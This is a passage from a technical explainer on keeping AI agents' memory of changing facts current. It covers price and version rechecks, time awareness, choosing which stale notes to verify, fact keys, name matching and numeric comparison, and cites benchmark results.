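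The second standard is the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe, OpenAI and Meta developed jointly, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The protocol's *Checkout* documentation specifies that every call returns the latest authoritative state of the checkout. A careful purchase of plan P could go like this.

1. The agent creates a checkout session for plan P.
2. It retrieves the session and reads the current total, $50.
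3. Its software compares $50 with the $40 that the customer approved.
4. Because the amounts differ, the agent asks the customer before it pays.

The third step has to happen in the agent's own software because the request that completes the purchase has fields for payment data and optional buyer details, but not for the total the agent expected. The price could still change between the second step and the payment. If it changes once every 30 days on average, the chance of a change in a ten-second gap is about four in a million, which is negligible for most purchases. Given the new price, the agent also has to recheck other notes, such as the one saying that ten seats fit the monthly budget.

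Package registries are less certain to return the newest value. According to PyPI's *Introduction*, PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, caches all API responses, so an agent that asks for the latest version just before installing a package may get a slightly old answer. For most of its APIs, response headers show whether the answer came from a cache. Its *Index API* also returns each project's most recent serial number, which an agent can save and compare at the next lookup.

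### Whether agents notice that time has passed

Fielding and colleagues specify that a cache without a clock must recheck every response before each use. A language model has no clock either, so it has access to the current time only if its context includes it.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models use elapsed time when they decide whether to repeat a tool call. The researchers wrote 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, from published regulations that hardly change to stock prices that change within seconds. In each conversation, the agent looks something up before the user asks a question that depends on it. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before that question.

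At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly preferred one option. They scored each model by averaging how often it called the tool when people wanted a call and how often it answered directly when they didn't. A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random.

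The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models called the tool more often when they could see the time, but they did so whether or not a check was needed, so they didn't get much better at telling when to check. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they judged age partly by the number of messages.

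Reasoning before answering made little difference. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts from Qwen3 models contained a timestamp, even though every message had one. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples noticeably helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Training on part of the dataset greatly improved models of up to 8 billion parameters.

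All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 65% ceiling may no longer hold. The scores also measure agreement with human judgment, and people might misjudge how fast a value changes. Later work has tried other ways to supply the time. *ChronoState* (2026), for example, gives the model elapsed time as a hidden number instead of visible text.

### Which notes agents choose to check

An agent that can make only a few checks has to choose which stored facts to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* tested sixteen models on this choice. In its main scenario, the agent inherits six one-line notes about a company's past decisions, each linked to an archived source record. On day 76, with the company's results declining, the agent may inspect two records. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, and the agent picks one of five actions.

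One note contains a ban on reusing a targeted discount that reportedly hurt customer retention. In half of the runs, a newer record lifted the ban on day 68, but the note didn't change. An agent would receive the newer record only if it requested the source record. Otherwise, it would see the same notes whether or not the ban still applied.

The first six models, three from Anthropic's Claude family and three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, inspected that record in 20.1% of 900 runs, and in 23.1% of runs in a replication. When the note contained neutral text in place of the bad result and the ban, they inspected it in 66.9% of runs, and in 72.9% in the replication. The models apparently check less when a note states a rule that sounds settled.

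In 116 of the 150 runs where the ban no longer applied, the agents still followed it. All 32 agents that had inspected the record chose the action that the current record supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that hadn't. These agents used the correction whenever they found it, unlike the models in earlier tests that saw two undated values. The archive probably helped by stating which record was current.

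The experiment then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the critical record. Decisions consistent with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, and with ten further models they rose from 92 to 247 out of 250. A real system couldn't copy this method because it wouldn't know which note was outdated, but the result shows that the agent's choice of records strongly affects its decisions. Among the ten further models, the share of runs that missed the record ranged from 12% to 100%.

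*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* also tested selection aids that don't reveal which note is outdated.

| Aid | Effect with two checks |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent to prefer notes that state a limit or ban on a possible action | It inspected the critical record in 99.7% of runs, and decisions consistent with the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150 |
| Tell the agent to prefer the oldest notes | No change in inspections or decisions |
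| Show the date of the latest source record beside each note | No clear change in inspections (−4.0 points, with a 95% interval from −11.3 to +3.3) |

In terms of the cost rule, the first aid directs checks to the notes where an error would do the most harm, while the other two use age or signs of change to judge how likely a note is to be stale. That likelihood alone is a poor guide when several notes are out of date and only one affects the decision.

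However, the test conditions favored the first aid. The store contained three bans, so checking two of them at random would have found the outdated one 67% of the time. With a single check, agents following the rule found it in 43.7% of runs, compared with 33% for a random choice. The outdated ban also applied to the most attractive action. In a store where current rules matter just as much, agents using the same aid could use up their checks on rules that are still valid.

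An agent told exactly which record to check may not check it. A follow-up study, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), tested a "verify priority" field in the notes that either named a record by its identifier or described what kind of record to check. Across six models, agents checked the intended record 35 percentage points more often with the description than with the identifier. Claude Opus 5 followed the description in 40 of 40 runs and the identifier in none, while the GPT-5.6 models followed both. When the field contained the description followed by the identifier, Opus 5 almost never checked the intended record. On nine other models, the description's advantage was only about 7 points and failed the test that Nakayashiki had set in advance.

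Since small changes in wording can have such large effects, a developer shouldn't rely on a prompt for a check that must happen. Ordinary software can calculate a note's age, compare it with a limit, and call the price tool before letting the agent place an order.

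## Matching a new result to the fact already stored

When the price tool returns $50 on 20 June, the system has to recognise it as a new value for the price in the $40 note. Otherwise it saves the $50 as a separate fact and never compares the two prices. If it matches the $50 to the wrong note, it may replace a price that is still correct.

### What to save with each value

The sentence "Plan P costs $40 a month" omits which country the price applies to, whether it includes tax, and its source. A structured record has a field for each. The table below shows one record for the subscription price and one for a package version. The package record is based on a test case by Yadav, in which a software project pins numpy, a Python package, at version 1.24.0 (so that it installs exactly that version) and later at 1.26.4. The other details are invented.

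| Field | Price | Package version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Acme Analytics plan P | numpy |
| Attribute | Subscription price | Pinned version |
| Value | 40 | 1.24.0 |
| Unit | US dollars per seat per month | None |
| Qualifiers | Region: US; billing: monthly; tax: excluded | Project: billing-service; branch: main; platform: Linux |
| Source | Price tool, with the request it received | Read of requirements.txt |
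| Observed time | 3 March | 3 March |
| Valid time | Includes 3 March; start and end unknown | From 12 January, when a developer committed the change |

The subject, attribute and qualifiers together make up the fact key.

The key excludes the source because two sources can report the same fact, and it excludes the times because a later observation of the price still has to match the earlier one. Observed time is when the source gave the value. It can be earlier than recorded time, for example if the agent copies a price from a page it downloaded last week.

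The unit usually stays out of the key as well. If the price tool switches from "50 dollars" to "5,000 cents", the key should still match so that the system can convert the amounts and compare them. But currency belongs in the key as a qualifier when a vendor sets separate dollar and euro prices for the same customers, because those are two facts that can change independently.

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar records in a memory shared by groups of agents. When the memory tracks the state of a software project, each record's key consists of an entity, an attribute, a branch and an environment. A database setting can then have one value in production and another in testing without either replacing the other.

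*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stores a key, subject, relation and value, along with the passage that supports the value, an identifier for its source and information about its order in time. For each accepted value, the system adds a version number, a link to the previous version, a status and the time it was saved. It has no separate field for qualifiers, so a region or billing period would have to go into the subject or the relation.

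### Keys that are too coarse or too fine

The key used to match a new result to a stored fact needs enough detail to keep different facts separate, but not so much that an update fails to match the fact it should replace. If the store holds the $40 price from the table, for example, the key determines whether the agent compares a new result with that price.

| Fact key in use | New result | Outcome |
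|---|---|---|
| Plan P, price | $32 a month with annual billing | The system replaces $40, although customers who pay monthly are still charged $40 |
| Plan P, price, US, monthly billing, before tax | $50 a month with monthly billing | The system finds the $40 record and can compare the values |
| The same, plus "spring pricing page" | $50 from the price tool | The keys differ, so the store keeps both prices as current |

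The first row is a false drop. The third row leaves the store as it would be without any check. A false drop is worse if the system deletes old values, because a system that keeps them as history can undo the drop.

A stored fact about "the numpy version" could mean the latest release in the registry, the version pinned in a project's file, or the version installed on a particular machine. A developer who pins an old version on purpose doesn't want a registry lookup to overwrite the record of that choice.

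Some results omit a qualifier. If the price tool returns $48 with no tax information, the vendor may have raised the price, or $48 may be the old $40 plus 20% tax. The record should list the tax treatment as "unknown" instead of leaving it blank, so that the system doesn't treat a missing detail as a match. The system can then repeat the request with the tax treatment specified, or keep both values and mark the match as uncertain.

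Loose matching of keys can merge different facts or fail to match two records of the same fact. Cui and colleagues treat two records as the same fact if their subjects and relations match exactly or have a word overlap of at least 0.60. Overlap is the number of words the two keys share divided by the number of different words across both. "Acme Analytics monthly price" and "Acme Analytics annual price" share three of five words, or 0.60, so the rule would merge two different prices. "Acme Analytics monthly price" and "Acme Analytics subscription fee" share two of six, or 0.33, so the rule would keep them separate even if they referred to the same charge. A developer could prevent the incorrect merge by requiring qualifiers such as "monthly" and "annual" to match exactly and allowing loose matching only on names.

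*MemForest* (2026) applies a stricter rule, in which a language model merges similar facts only if they have the same date, occurrence, entity, quantity and role. If a user "rents with Alice" and later "rents alone", the system stores two facts with separate dates. This rule is a sensible way to remove duplicates without losing information, but it also keeps prices of $40 and $50 as separate facts. The system still needs a key that excludes the value so that it can detect that one price replaced the other.

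### Getting the key from a tool call or from prose

The request is often the safest source of the key for a tool result. If the agent asks for the price of plan "P" in the US with monthly billing, the request already contains the subject and most of the qualifiers, and the name of the returned field supplies the attribute. Ordinary software can copy these into the record without a language model interpreting any text. An identifier assigned by the vendor is better than a display name, because the vendor may rename plan P "Plan Plus" and keep the identifier.

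This only works if the older note has a key too. If the agent wrote the note as free text or took it from a conversation, the system has to extract the key from the wording. Yadav's system, MemStrata, uses a language model to turn a sentence into a subject, a relation and an object, where the object is the one value that could change. From "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds in this project's config.toml", the model should extract the subject "the SESSION_TIMEOUT setting in config.toml", the relation "is" and the object "1800 seconds". When a later sentence gives 3,600 seconds, the subject and relation stay the same, so MemStrata can retire the old value.

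The instructions to the model forbid putting the value in the subject, which matters most when the changing value is itself a name. If a developer renames the function "get_user_by_id" to "fetch_user", a key built on the function's name would change too. The instructions therefore ask the model to describe what the function does (finding a user's record from its primary key) in the subject and to use the function's name as the value.

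The extractor produced clean matches for 97% of the test cases about code changes, where the old and new sentences followed one template and differed only in the value. When Yadav put the changing value in free prose, the rate fell to about 44%, partly because many sentences contained several values. A second version of the instructions lets the model return one record for each value. Given a sentence saying that a proxy listens on port 8080 and an admin interface on port 9090, the model should return two records with different subjects.

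Zhou and colleagues also found that extraction was the weak step. They trained small additions to a 14-billion-parameter model for three tasks: extracting records from notes about a software project, comparing two records, and updating the memory. They tested it on five commit histories (a commit is a saved set of code changes), each time leaving the tested history out of training. Comparison and updating scored a perfect 1.00, but extraction averaged 0.30 and scored zero on one history. Extraction rose to 0.48 when the model first chose which subjects and attributes the note supported and then filled in the values, although the score fell on one history.

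A system may label its notes correctly but leave out some labels. In an audit of 300 facts, *MemForest* had filed some under the people or things they mentioned. Of these 127 filings, 124 were valid, but only 9 included every entity the fact belonged under. *MemForest* can still find the incompletely filed facts in other ways, but a system that searched for a match only under the entity's name would often miss the older note and save the update as a new fact.

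### What embedding similarity can and can't do

The store's search already scores how similar two texts are, so a developer might try using that score instead of a key. Yadav tested this on 98 labelled pairs of statements with the nomic-embed-text embedding model.

| Relation of the second statement to the first | Pairs | Average similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate: says the same thing | 32 | 0.800 | 0.489–1.000 |
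| Contradiction: gives a conflicting value | 22 | 0.812 | 0.534–1.000 |
| Merge: adds detail | 22 | 0.938 | 0.884–0.986 |
| Novel: covers something else | 22 | 0.477 | 0.408–0.615 |

Contradictions were slightly more similar to the original than duplicates were. Changing a value often alters only one word, while restating a fact may alter most of them. The difference of 0.012 means little with so few pairs, but the two ranges overlap heavily. Yadav measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen duplicate scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of another kind, and found a value of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

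Yadav then tried treating every pair above a threshold as a duplicate, with thresholds from 0.80 to 0.98. The best precision, the share of accepted pairs that really were duplicates, was 0.667 at a threshold of 0.98. At that setting, the rule accepted 15 pairs, of which 10 were duplicates, and missed another 22 duplicates. If the rule mistook a contradiction for a duplicate, the system would discard an update as a repetition. Yadav considers 0.95 the minimum precision for a safe automatic rule.

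Similarity did much better at ruling out unrelated statements. A cut-off of 0.59 excluded 20 of the 22 novel pairs and only 3 of the 76 others. Similarity can therefore produce a shortlist of notes that may concern the same fact, but another method has to confirm the match. The novel pairs may also have been easy to exclude. The monthly prices of plan P and plan Q are different facts, but they would probably score much higher than 0.59.

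Embedding models also represent numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 models on 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differed only in their number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", one answer might give 220 and the other 180. A model passed if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Across 18 number formats, the models averaged 54% accuracy; random choice would score 50%.

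Scores varied with the number format. The models averaged 50.0% on four-digit whole numbers and 51.1% on numbers with two decimal places, a common format for prices. The best single score was 74.2%, for numbers such as 0.8. Models built on large language models scored 56%, compared with 51% for older designs.

Judging whether 220 is above 200 is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, so these scores don't directly measure how well an embedding would register a price change. In a more direct test, Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 sentences that were identical except for the size of a shareholding, from 1 to 1,000, and measured the similarity between the embeddings of neighbouring sentences. The scores were all close to 1. When they embedded the numbers alone, the scores were lower and more varied, so the surrounding words evidently determined most of each sentence's embedding.

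A stored note that lists $40 and a new result that lists $50 have similar embeddings, which can help the system shortlist the note. To detect a contradiction, the system then has to compare the actual values instead of their embeddings.

### Matching by name

When an older note has no identifier, the system has to recognise the note's subject by name. Murshed compared several ways of doing this on StaleBench's 468 test facts. As each statement arrived, the system decided whether it described a fact already in the store and, if so, overwrote the older statement.

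The methods worked as follows:

- **Similarity threshold:** match the closest stored statement if its similarity is at least a set level, which was 0.60 in the test with full names.
- **Exact name:** look for a name from a list of known subjects, spelled exactly as it is in the list.
- **Fuzzy name:** take each run of capitalised words and find the listed name that shares the most three-letter sequences with it.
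- **Alias table:** use the same list plus every short form of each name.
- **Perfect matcher:** use the correct answer from the dataset, to show how well matching could work.

In the full-name test, every statement used the subject's full name. In the short-name test (the "Ebrard" example from earlier), later statements use a shortened name where one exists. The last two columns come from the short-name test and don't account for the search step. A split fact has its versions spread over several records, which happens when a key is too fine. A mixed record contains statements about more than one fact, which happens when a key is too coarse.

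| Matching method | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short names | Split facts | Mixed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% | 55.3% | 98 |
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% | 89.3% | 3 |
| Fuzzy name | 96.8% | 71.4% | 13.2% | 35 |
| Alias table | 97.2% | 77.6% | 6.6% | 25 |
| Perfect matcher | 97.9% | 82.7% | 0% | 0 |

Exact matching was almost as good as a perfect matcher when statements used full names, but with short names it did little better than plain similarity search with no matching, which scored 11.1%. A statement about "Ebrard" doesn't contain "Marcelo Ebrard", so the system treated it as a new fact and kept the old one. A developer who tested only on templated notes would see exact matching score 97.2% and might conclude that it was good enough.

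The similarity threshold produced both kinds of error even with full names. It overwrote a stored statement 482 times, and 73 of those overwrites destroyed a statement about a different fact. As a result, 26 facts had no version left in the store. Choosing a better threshold is difficult because the best value depends on the data. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 across Murshed's tests, and finding it required examples with known answers.

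Even the perfect matcher failed on 17.3% of the short-name questions. It always kept the right statement, but a similarity search for "Marcelo Ebrard" didn't always find a statement that contained only "Ebrard".

#### Resolving the name in the question

The system can avoid this failure by applying the same name matching to the question. It identifies the subject as Marcelo Ebrard and fetches the statements filed under that subject, newest first, so it no longer relies on the question and the statement having similar embeddings. Murshed tested this with and without overwriting older statements. The results below are for short names.

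| Method | Current version first | Outdated version first | Wrong fact first | Both versions in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy names, overwriting only | 71.4% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| Fuzzy names, question lookup only | 83.1% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 98.3% |
| Fuzzy names, both | 83.1% | 12.2% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Alias table, overwriting only | 77.6% | 5.3% | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Alias table, both | 91.2% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

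Looking up the question's subject greatly reduced misses but hardly affected stale answers. Overwriting kept the old and new versions from appearing together in the context. A system needs both steps, and overwriting adds little work because it reuses the lookup's name list and matching rule.

Applying fuzzy matching to the subject in the question as well as to saved statements also let it beat an alias table used only for saving, by 83.1% to 77.6%. It lost this advantage when Murshed used nicknames and spellings from Wikidata and Wikipedia, with mechanical short forms for subjects that had none. Fuzzy matching on both sides then scored 67.9%, while the alias table scored 70.1% when used only for saving and 95.9% when used on both sides. The table can link "VR46" to the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, which fuzzy matching cannot do by comparing letters.

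An ordinary agent would probably do worse than these figures, because the test conditions were favourable. The alias table contained every short form in the test. The name list held exactly the subjects that the questions asked about, and when Murshed expanded it to 2,995 names, the gap between fuzzy matching with overwriting and the perfect matcher grew from 11.3 to 28.6 points. Every question also used a full name, but a real user might not name the subject at all, as in "And what does it cost now?"

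The test also barely measured whether a system can match attributes, because its 468 facts covered 467 subjects and identifying the subject almost always identified the fact. A store of subscription details might hold a price, a seat limit and a storage limit for the same plan. A system that matched by subject alone would overwrite the price with the seat limit.

#### Asking a language model

A language model could match new statements to stored ones without a name list or alias table. For each new statement, Murshed showed GLM-4.6 the four most similar stored statements and asked which, if any, described the same fact. The current version ranked first for 84.6% of questions with full names, slightly less often than with the similarity threshold, and for 45.9% with short names.

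When the fact was already in the store, the search step included the right candidate among its four results in 97.0% of cases with full names and 86.1% with short ones. The model's main error was missing matches. In the short-name test, it left 52.4% of facts split but produced only 10 mixed records.

The test used one model with one prompt, and the model had neither the list of names nor the table of aliases. A newer model with the list might well do better, but Murshed didn't test this. The method also needed 994 model calls for 995 statements, while the other methods needed none. It makes sense to try identifiers and known names first and use the model only for notes that they can't match.

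### Facts that don't fit a record

The layout assumes that a fact has one value and that a change replaces that value. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) tested how often software changes fit this pattern. It used SWE-bench, a collection of problems reported in public Python projects, each with the code change that fixed it. A pipeline tried to express each fix as one old value and one new value.

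A fix passed only if its old and new values differed and each had at most 40 characters and four tokens. The extractor also had to produce the same subject and relation for the old and new sentences, with the old and new values as their respective objects. Of 707 fixes, 130 (18.4%) passed.

The other 577 include any fix that the extractor handled badly, so the figure depends partly on the extractor. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) used a language model to sort these rejected fixes by type. The model assigned 405 to logic or control flow (the order in which a program runs its steps), 109 to structure, 6 to value changes, 1 to renaming and 56 to other types.

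These labels are weak evidence. The model was given only the beginning of each report and code change, and the software recorded "logic" whenever it couldn't read the model's answer. Yadav checked 82 labels by hand and agreed with only 32. Cohen's kappa was 0.144, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A later program that compared whole files found a change it could express as a record in 38 more fixes, which would raise the total to 23.8%. However, nobody checked all of them to see whether that change was the main point of the fix.

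The 18.4% figure has little relevance to prices or version numbers, because a price lookup normally returns a single value, while a bug fix usually changes how a program behaves. It is more relevant to a coding agent's notes. Suppose an agent has saved "The export function skips empty rows", and a developer changes how the function decides which rows are empty. The note may now be misleading, although no value in it has changed. Yadav suggests a weaker safeguard for such notes, which is to mark them as possibly out of date when the underlying code changes and read the current code.

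Some facts have several correct values at once. A package may support Python 3.11 and 3.12, and a new result showing support for 3.13 may add to the list without replacing anything. Murshed ran a larger version of StaleBench in which 2,436 of the 2,904 test facts had more than one value in at least one year. With full names, a perfect matcher that kept one record per fact retrieved 89.0% of the currently valid values. A search that deleted nothing and gave newer statements extra weight retrieved 94.0%. The record for such a fact needs to hold a set of values, and the system needs to determine whether a new result gives the whole set or only one member.

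A fixed layout can also leave out details that turn out to matter. In scenarios that Zhou and colleagues designed, a memory built from records scored 0.83 on questions about a software project, and the best running summary scored 0.70. But in scenarios built from two real commit histories, the records scored 0.51 and a summary written in one pass scored 0.61. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of attributes missed evidence scattered thinly through the commits. Yadav's MemStrata keeps the original sentence with each record, so a detail that has no field is still available to the agent.

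## Deciding whether two numbers contradict each other

Once the system has matched the new price of $50 to the stored $40, it has two different numbers under one fact key. The price may have changed, or one number might include tax, cover a year instead of a month, or be a rounded version of the other.

Such differences are common even in data that people rely on. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) compared 2011 stock figures from 55 websites and flight details from 38. The sites gave more than one value for 70% of the items. Li and colleagues attribute nearly half of these disagreements to ambiguity, 30% to mistakes and only 20% to outdated data. An agent that calls the same price tool twice should meet less ambiguity, but its notes may also come from web pages, emails and conversations. If it treated every difference as an update, it would often replace a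 correct value.

### A procedure for one pair

Ordinary software can do most of the comparison:

1. Parse each value into a number, a unit and any word that limits its precision, such as "about" or "from".
2. Convert both values to the same unit, currency and period.
3. Align the qualifiers. If a calculation can remove a difference, as it can for tax at a known rate, adjust the number. Otherwise, record that the two values describe different things.
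4. Turn each number into the interval of true values that could lie behind it.
5. Check whether the intervals overlap.
6. Classify the pair.

The interval depends on rounding. Someone who writes "1.2 million" has probably rounded to the nearest 100,000, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 1,150,000 and 1,250,000. In general, if x is the stated number and u is the rounding unit, the interval runs from x − u/2 to x + u/2. Two values are compatible when their intervals overlap:

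|x₁ − x₂| < (u₁ + u₂)/2

The rounding unit is usually one cent for a price and 1 for a count of seats. Prices of $40.00 and $40.01 differ because one cent isn't less than (1 + 1)/2 cents. The software should do this arithmetic in whole cents, because floating-point subtraction gives slightly less than 0.01 for 40.01 − 40, and the two prices would be wrongly classified as compatible.

Conversion multiplies the rounding unit as well as the value. For example, $33.33 a month converts to $399.96 a year, with a rounding unit of 12 cents. That is compatible with an advertised $400 a year, because the difference of 4 cents is less than half the sum of the two rounding units, (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5 cents.

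The last step puts each pair into one of five classes.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The intervals overlap after conversion | $40 a month and $480 a year |
| Different in scope | A qualifier differs and no calculation removes the difference | $40 for US customers and $45 for Canadian customers |
| Update | The scope is the same, the intervals don't overlap, and the values come from different times | $40 on 3 March and $50 on 20 June |
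| Conflict | The scope is the same, the intervals don't overlap, and both values describe the same time | On 20 June, $50 from the price tool and $45 from the pricing page |
| Parsing error | The software misread a number or a unit | 5,000 cents read as $5,000 |

The label "update" is provisional, because the agent might have misread the page in March, which would produce the same two numbers but call for a revision instead. A difference between numbers from two sources at two times is also hard to interpret, since the sources might have disagreed all along. The simplest way to find out is to call the original source again.

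Software can often detect a parsing error from the ratio of the two numbers. A ratio of exactly 100 suggests that one value is in cents and the other in dollars, 12 suggests months and years, and 1,000 suggests milliseconds and seconds. A ratio of 1,000 can also come from a misread decimal separator, because "1.234" means 1,234 in Germany. When the software finds one of these ratios, it should reread the raw tool result before it reports a change. If a value is missing, it should report "unable to compare" rather than a match.

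### Prices, tax and currency

A price of $40 a month before tax is the same as $48 a month including 20% tax, because 40 × 1.20 = 48. An agent can make this conversion only if the record shows that the $48 includes tax and gives the rate.

Real prices rarely come to a whole number of cents after tax is added. At $39.99 before tax, the calculation gives $47.988, while the shop charges $47.99. A test for exact equality would report a change, but the interval rule wouldn't, because the 0.2-cent difference is well below the 1.1-cent limit.

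A price of $40 a month is equivalent to $480 a year. If the customer pays monthly and a web page merely shows the yearly total, the two numbers represent one fact. If the vendor requires $480 in advance, the billing qualifier differs, and the memory store should keep two facts because the vendor could later raise one price without the other.

Currency conversion can make an unchanged price look different. Suppose a vendor's price stays at €37 a month. That is $39.96 on 3 March, at $1.08 to the euro, and $42.55 on 20 June, at $1.15. An agent that stored only the dollar figure would conclude that the vendor had raised the price. It should store and compare prices in the currency the vendor charges.

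A language model can cause a similar false alarm when it writes a note. If the tool returns $39.99 and the model writes "about $40" or "$40", the next lookup will appear to show a one-cent price cut. Saving the raw value with the note prevents this.

A list price and a sale price differ in scope. Suppose the price tool returns a list price of $50 and a sale price of $40 that ends on 30 June. If the agent compares its March note of $40 with the sale price, it finds no change and will go on quoting $40 in July. The record therefore needs to include the type of price and, for a sale price, the end date. *A-TMA* (Shi, Tang and Tung, 2026), a design for handling changing facts in agent memory, allows for this by letting a new fact supersede an old one, coexist with it, or become a "scoped exception" that applies only under a condition.

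### Approximations and ranges

"About 1.2 million" is compatible with 1,234,567 because the difference, 34,567, is below the limit of roughly 50,000. If the note had contained "1.20 million", the extra zero would imply rounding to the nearest 10,000, so the limit would be about 5,000 and the values would be incompatible.

Zeros at the end of a whole number are hard to interpret. In a tool result, 1,200,000 may be an exact count, while in a news article it is probably rounded. The developer can set the rounding unit for each tool, but has to guess it for prose.

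Two values can be compatible even if the quantity has changed. If an agent noted in March that a website had "about 1.2 million" users and a tool returns 1,234,567 in June, the figures are compatible, but the March count might have been 1,180,000. A later result of 1,160,000 would also be compatible with the March note, though it is clearly lower than the June count. Once the agent has the exact count, it should compare later results with that, not the rough figure.

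Some systems widen approximate numbers by a fixed percentage instead. Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019) built a rule-based system for *EQUATE*, a set of tests of numerical reasoning. The system stores every quantity as a range. It treats "fewer than 10 apples" as any number up to 10, and extends a number marked "about" by 2% in each direction. Under that rule, "about 1.2 million" covers 1,176,000 to 1,224,000, which excludes 1,234,567.

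A range can express uncertainty or list permitted values, and overlap means something different in each case. An estimate of 20 to 30 hours is compatible with a later report of 25 hours. But if a package's supported Python versions change from 3.9–3.12 to 3.10–3.13, the fact has changed even though the ranges overlap, and anyone using 3.9 has lost support. For permitted values, the software should compare the two lower limits and the two upper limits.

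A phrase such as "plans from $40" gives only a lower limit. It is compatible with a price of $50 or $400, so it is almost useless for detecting a change.

### Version numbers

Version 3.10 is later than version 3.9, although 3.10 is smaller as a decimal. The dots in a version separate whole numbers, which the software should compare from left to right. Both versions start with 3, so the second numbers determine the order, and 10 is greater than 9. A program that read the versions as decimals would mistake an upgrade from 3.9 to 3.10 for a downgrade.

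Software that reads version 3.10 as an ordinary number may store it as 3.1, which is a different and much older version. YAML, a common format for configuration files, causes this mistake unless the version is in quotation marks. An agent should therefore save versions as text.

Some version numbers contain letters, such as "3.10rc1", a release candidate (a trial version) that precedes 3.10. Conventions differ between programming languages, so using the comparison function from the relevant packaging tools is safer than writing a new one.

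Rounding intervals don't apply to version numbers, but a short version number can refer to a whole series of releases. A note saying that a project uses "numpy 1.26" is compatible with a file that pins 1.26.4 if "1.26" refers to the series, but contradicts it if "1.26" refers to exactly release 1.26.0.

### Why one percentage tolerance can't fit every attribute

A developer might try to skip the intervals and ignore any difference below, say, 1%. The effect varies greatly from one attribute to another.

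| Attribute | Stored value | Values within 1% | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $40.00 | $39.60 to $40.40 | The check misses a 40-cent increase |
| Network port | 8080 | 8000 to 8160 | The check accepts 160 wrong ports |
| Year of a contract | 2026 | 2006 to 2046 | The check accepts almost any recent year |
| Visitors per day | 1,234,567 | 1,222,222 to 1,246,912 | Normal daily variation may trigger alerts |

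Li and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each attribute. They used ten minutes for times and 1% of the attribute's median value across all sources for other numbers. This is better than using one percentage for everything, but it still applies the same absolute tolerance to large and small values of an attribute. If the median share price is $30, the tolerance is 30 cents, which is 10% of a $3 share and 0.1% of a $300 share.

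A looser tolerance can accept values that break a firm requirement. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) describes a prototype check with a 10% tolerance on every number. In the paper's example, a customer wants a car with at least six seats for under $20,000, but the model records a minimum of five seats. Five differs from six by 16.7%, so the check catches the error. But it would accept 11 seats in place of 12, or a budget of $22,000 in place of $20,000. Hallak and colleagues call the tolerance a heuristic and say that compliance must be judged against the exact requirement.

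Part of the difficulty is that a tolerance is used to decide both whether a value has changed and whether the change matters. Rounding is relevant only to the first question, and the second depends on the decision being made. For the customer with a $450 budget and ten seats, an increase from $40 to $44 per seat keeps the plan within budget, but an increase to $46 does not. The agent should record both increases and compare the new total with the budget, instead of ignoring changes that fall within a tolerance.

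### Comparing by rule and by model

Software can compare only what it has parsed, so a developer may prefer to ask a language model whether the two statements conflict. Numerical conflicts are common enough for the choice to matter. In a 2008 study, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning collected real contradictions from Wikipedia and Google News. According to Ravichander and colleagues, 29% of these contradictions came from numbers, compared with 8.8% in the development set of a standard language test of the time.

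In EQUATE, a rule-based system handled such cases much better than early models did. Each test item is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first. The nine published models in the comparison did no better on average than always giving the most common answer. Ravichander and colleagues took matching pairs from news stories and altered a number in each, for example by changing 79 deaths to 80. On the 218 altered pairs, the best model, OpenAI's original GPT, scored 51.2%, while the rule-based system scored 98.1%.

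The rules also made many false rejections, scoring only 75.4% on the unaltered pairs, all of which matched. Language caused more problems than arithmetic. In "Two people were injured in the attack" and "Two people perpetrated the attack", the numbers and units agree, but the sentences describe different people. A well-chosen fact key should make this problem much rarer, because the system has already established that both numbers describe the same thing.

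Models have improved a lot since 2019. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested newer ones on fact-checked claims, together with the evidence. They changed the numbers in true claims. Some changes made the claim false, such as replacing 100,000 with 423,823. Others kept it true, such as replacing $1,025 with "about $1,000" or 25% with "between 20 and 30 percent".

| Model | Random wrong numbers rejected | Unaltered true claims accepted | Truthful roundings accepted | Truthful ranges accepted |
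|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.2% | 76.2% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| o3 | 88.7% | 75.8% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 82.7% | 60.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 89.7% | 71.5% | 68.2% | 61.7% |

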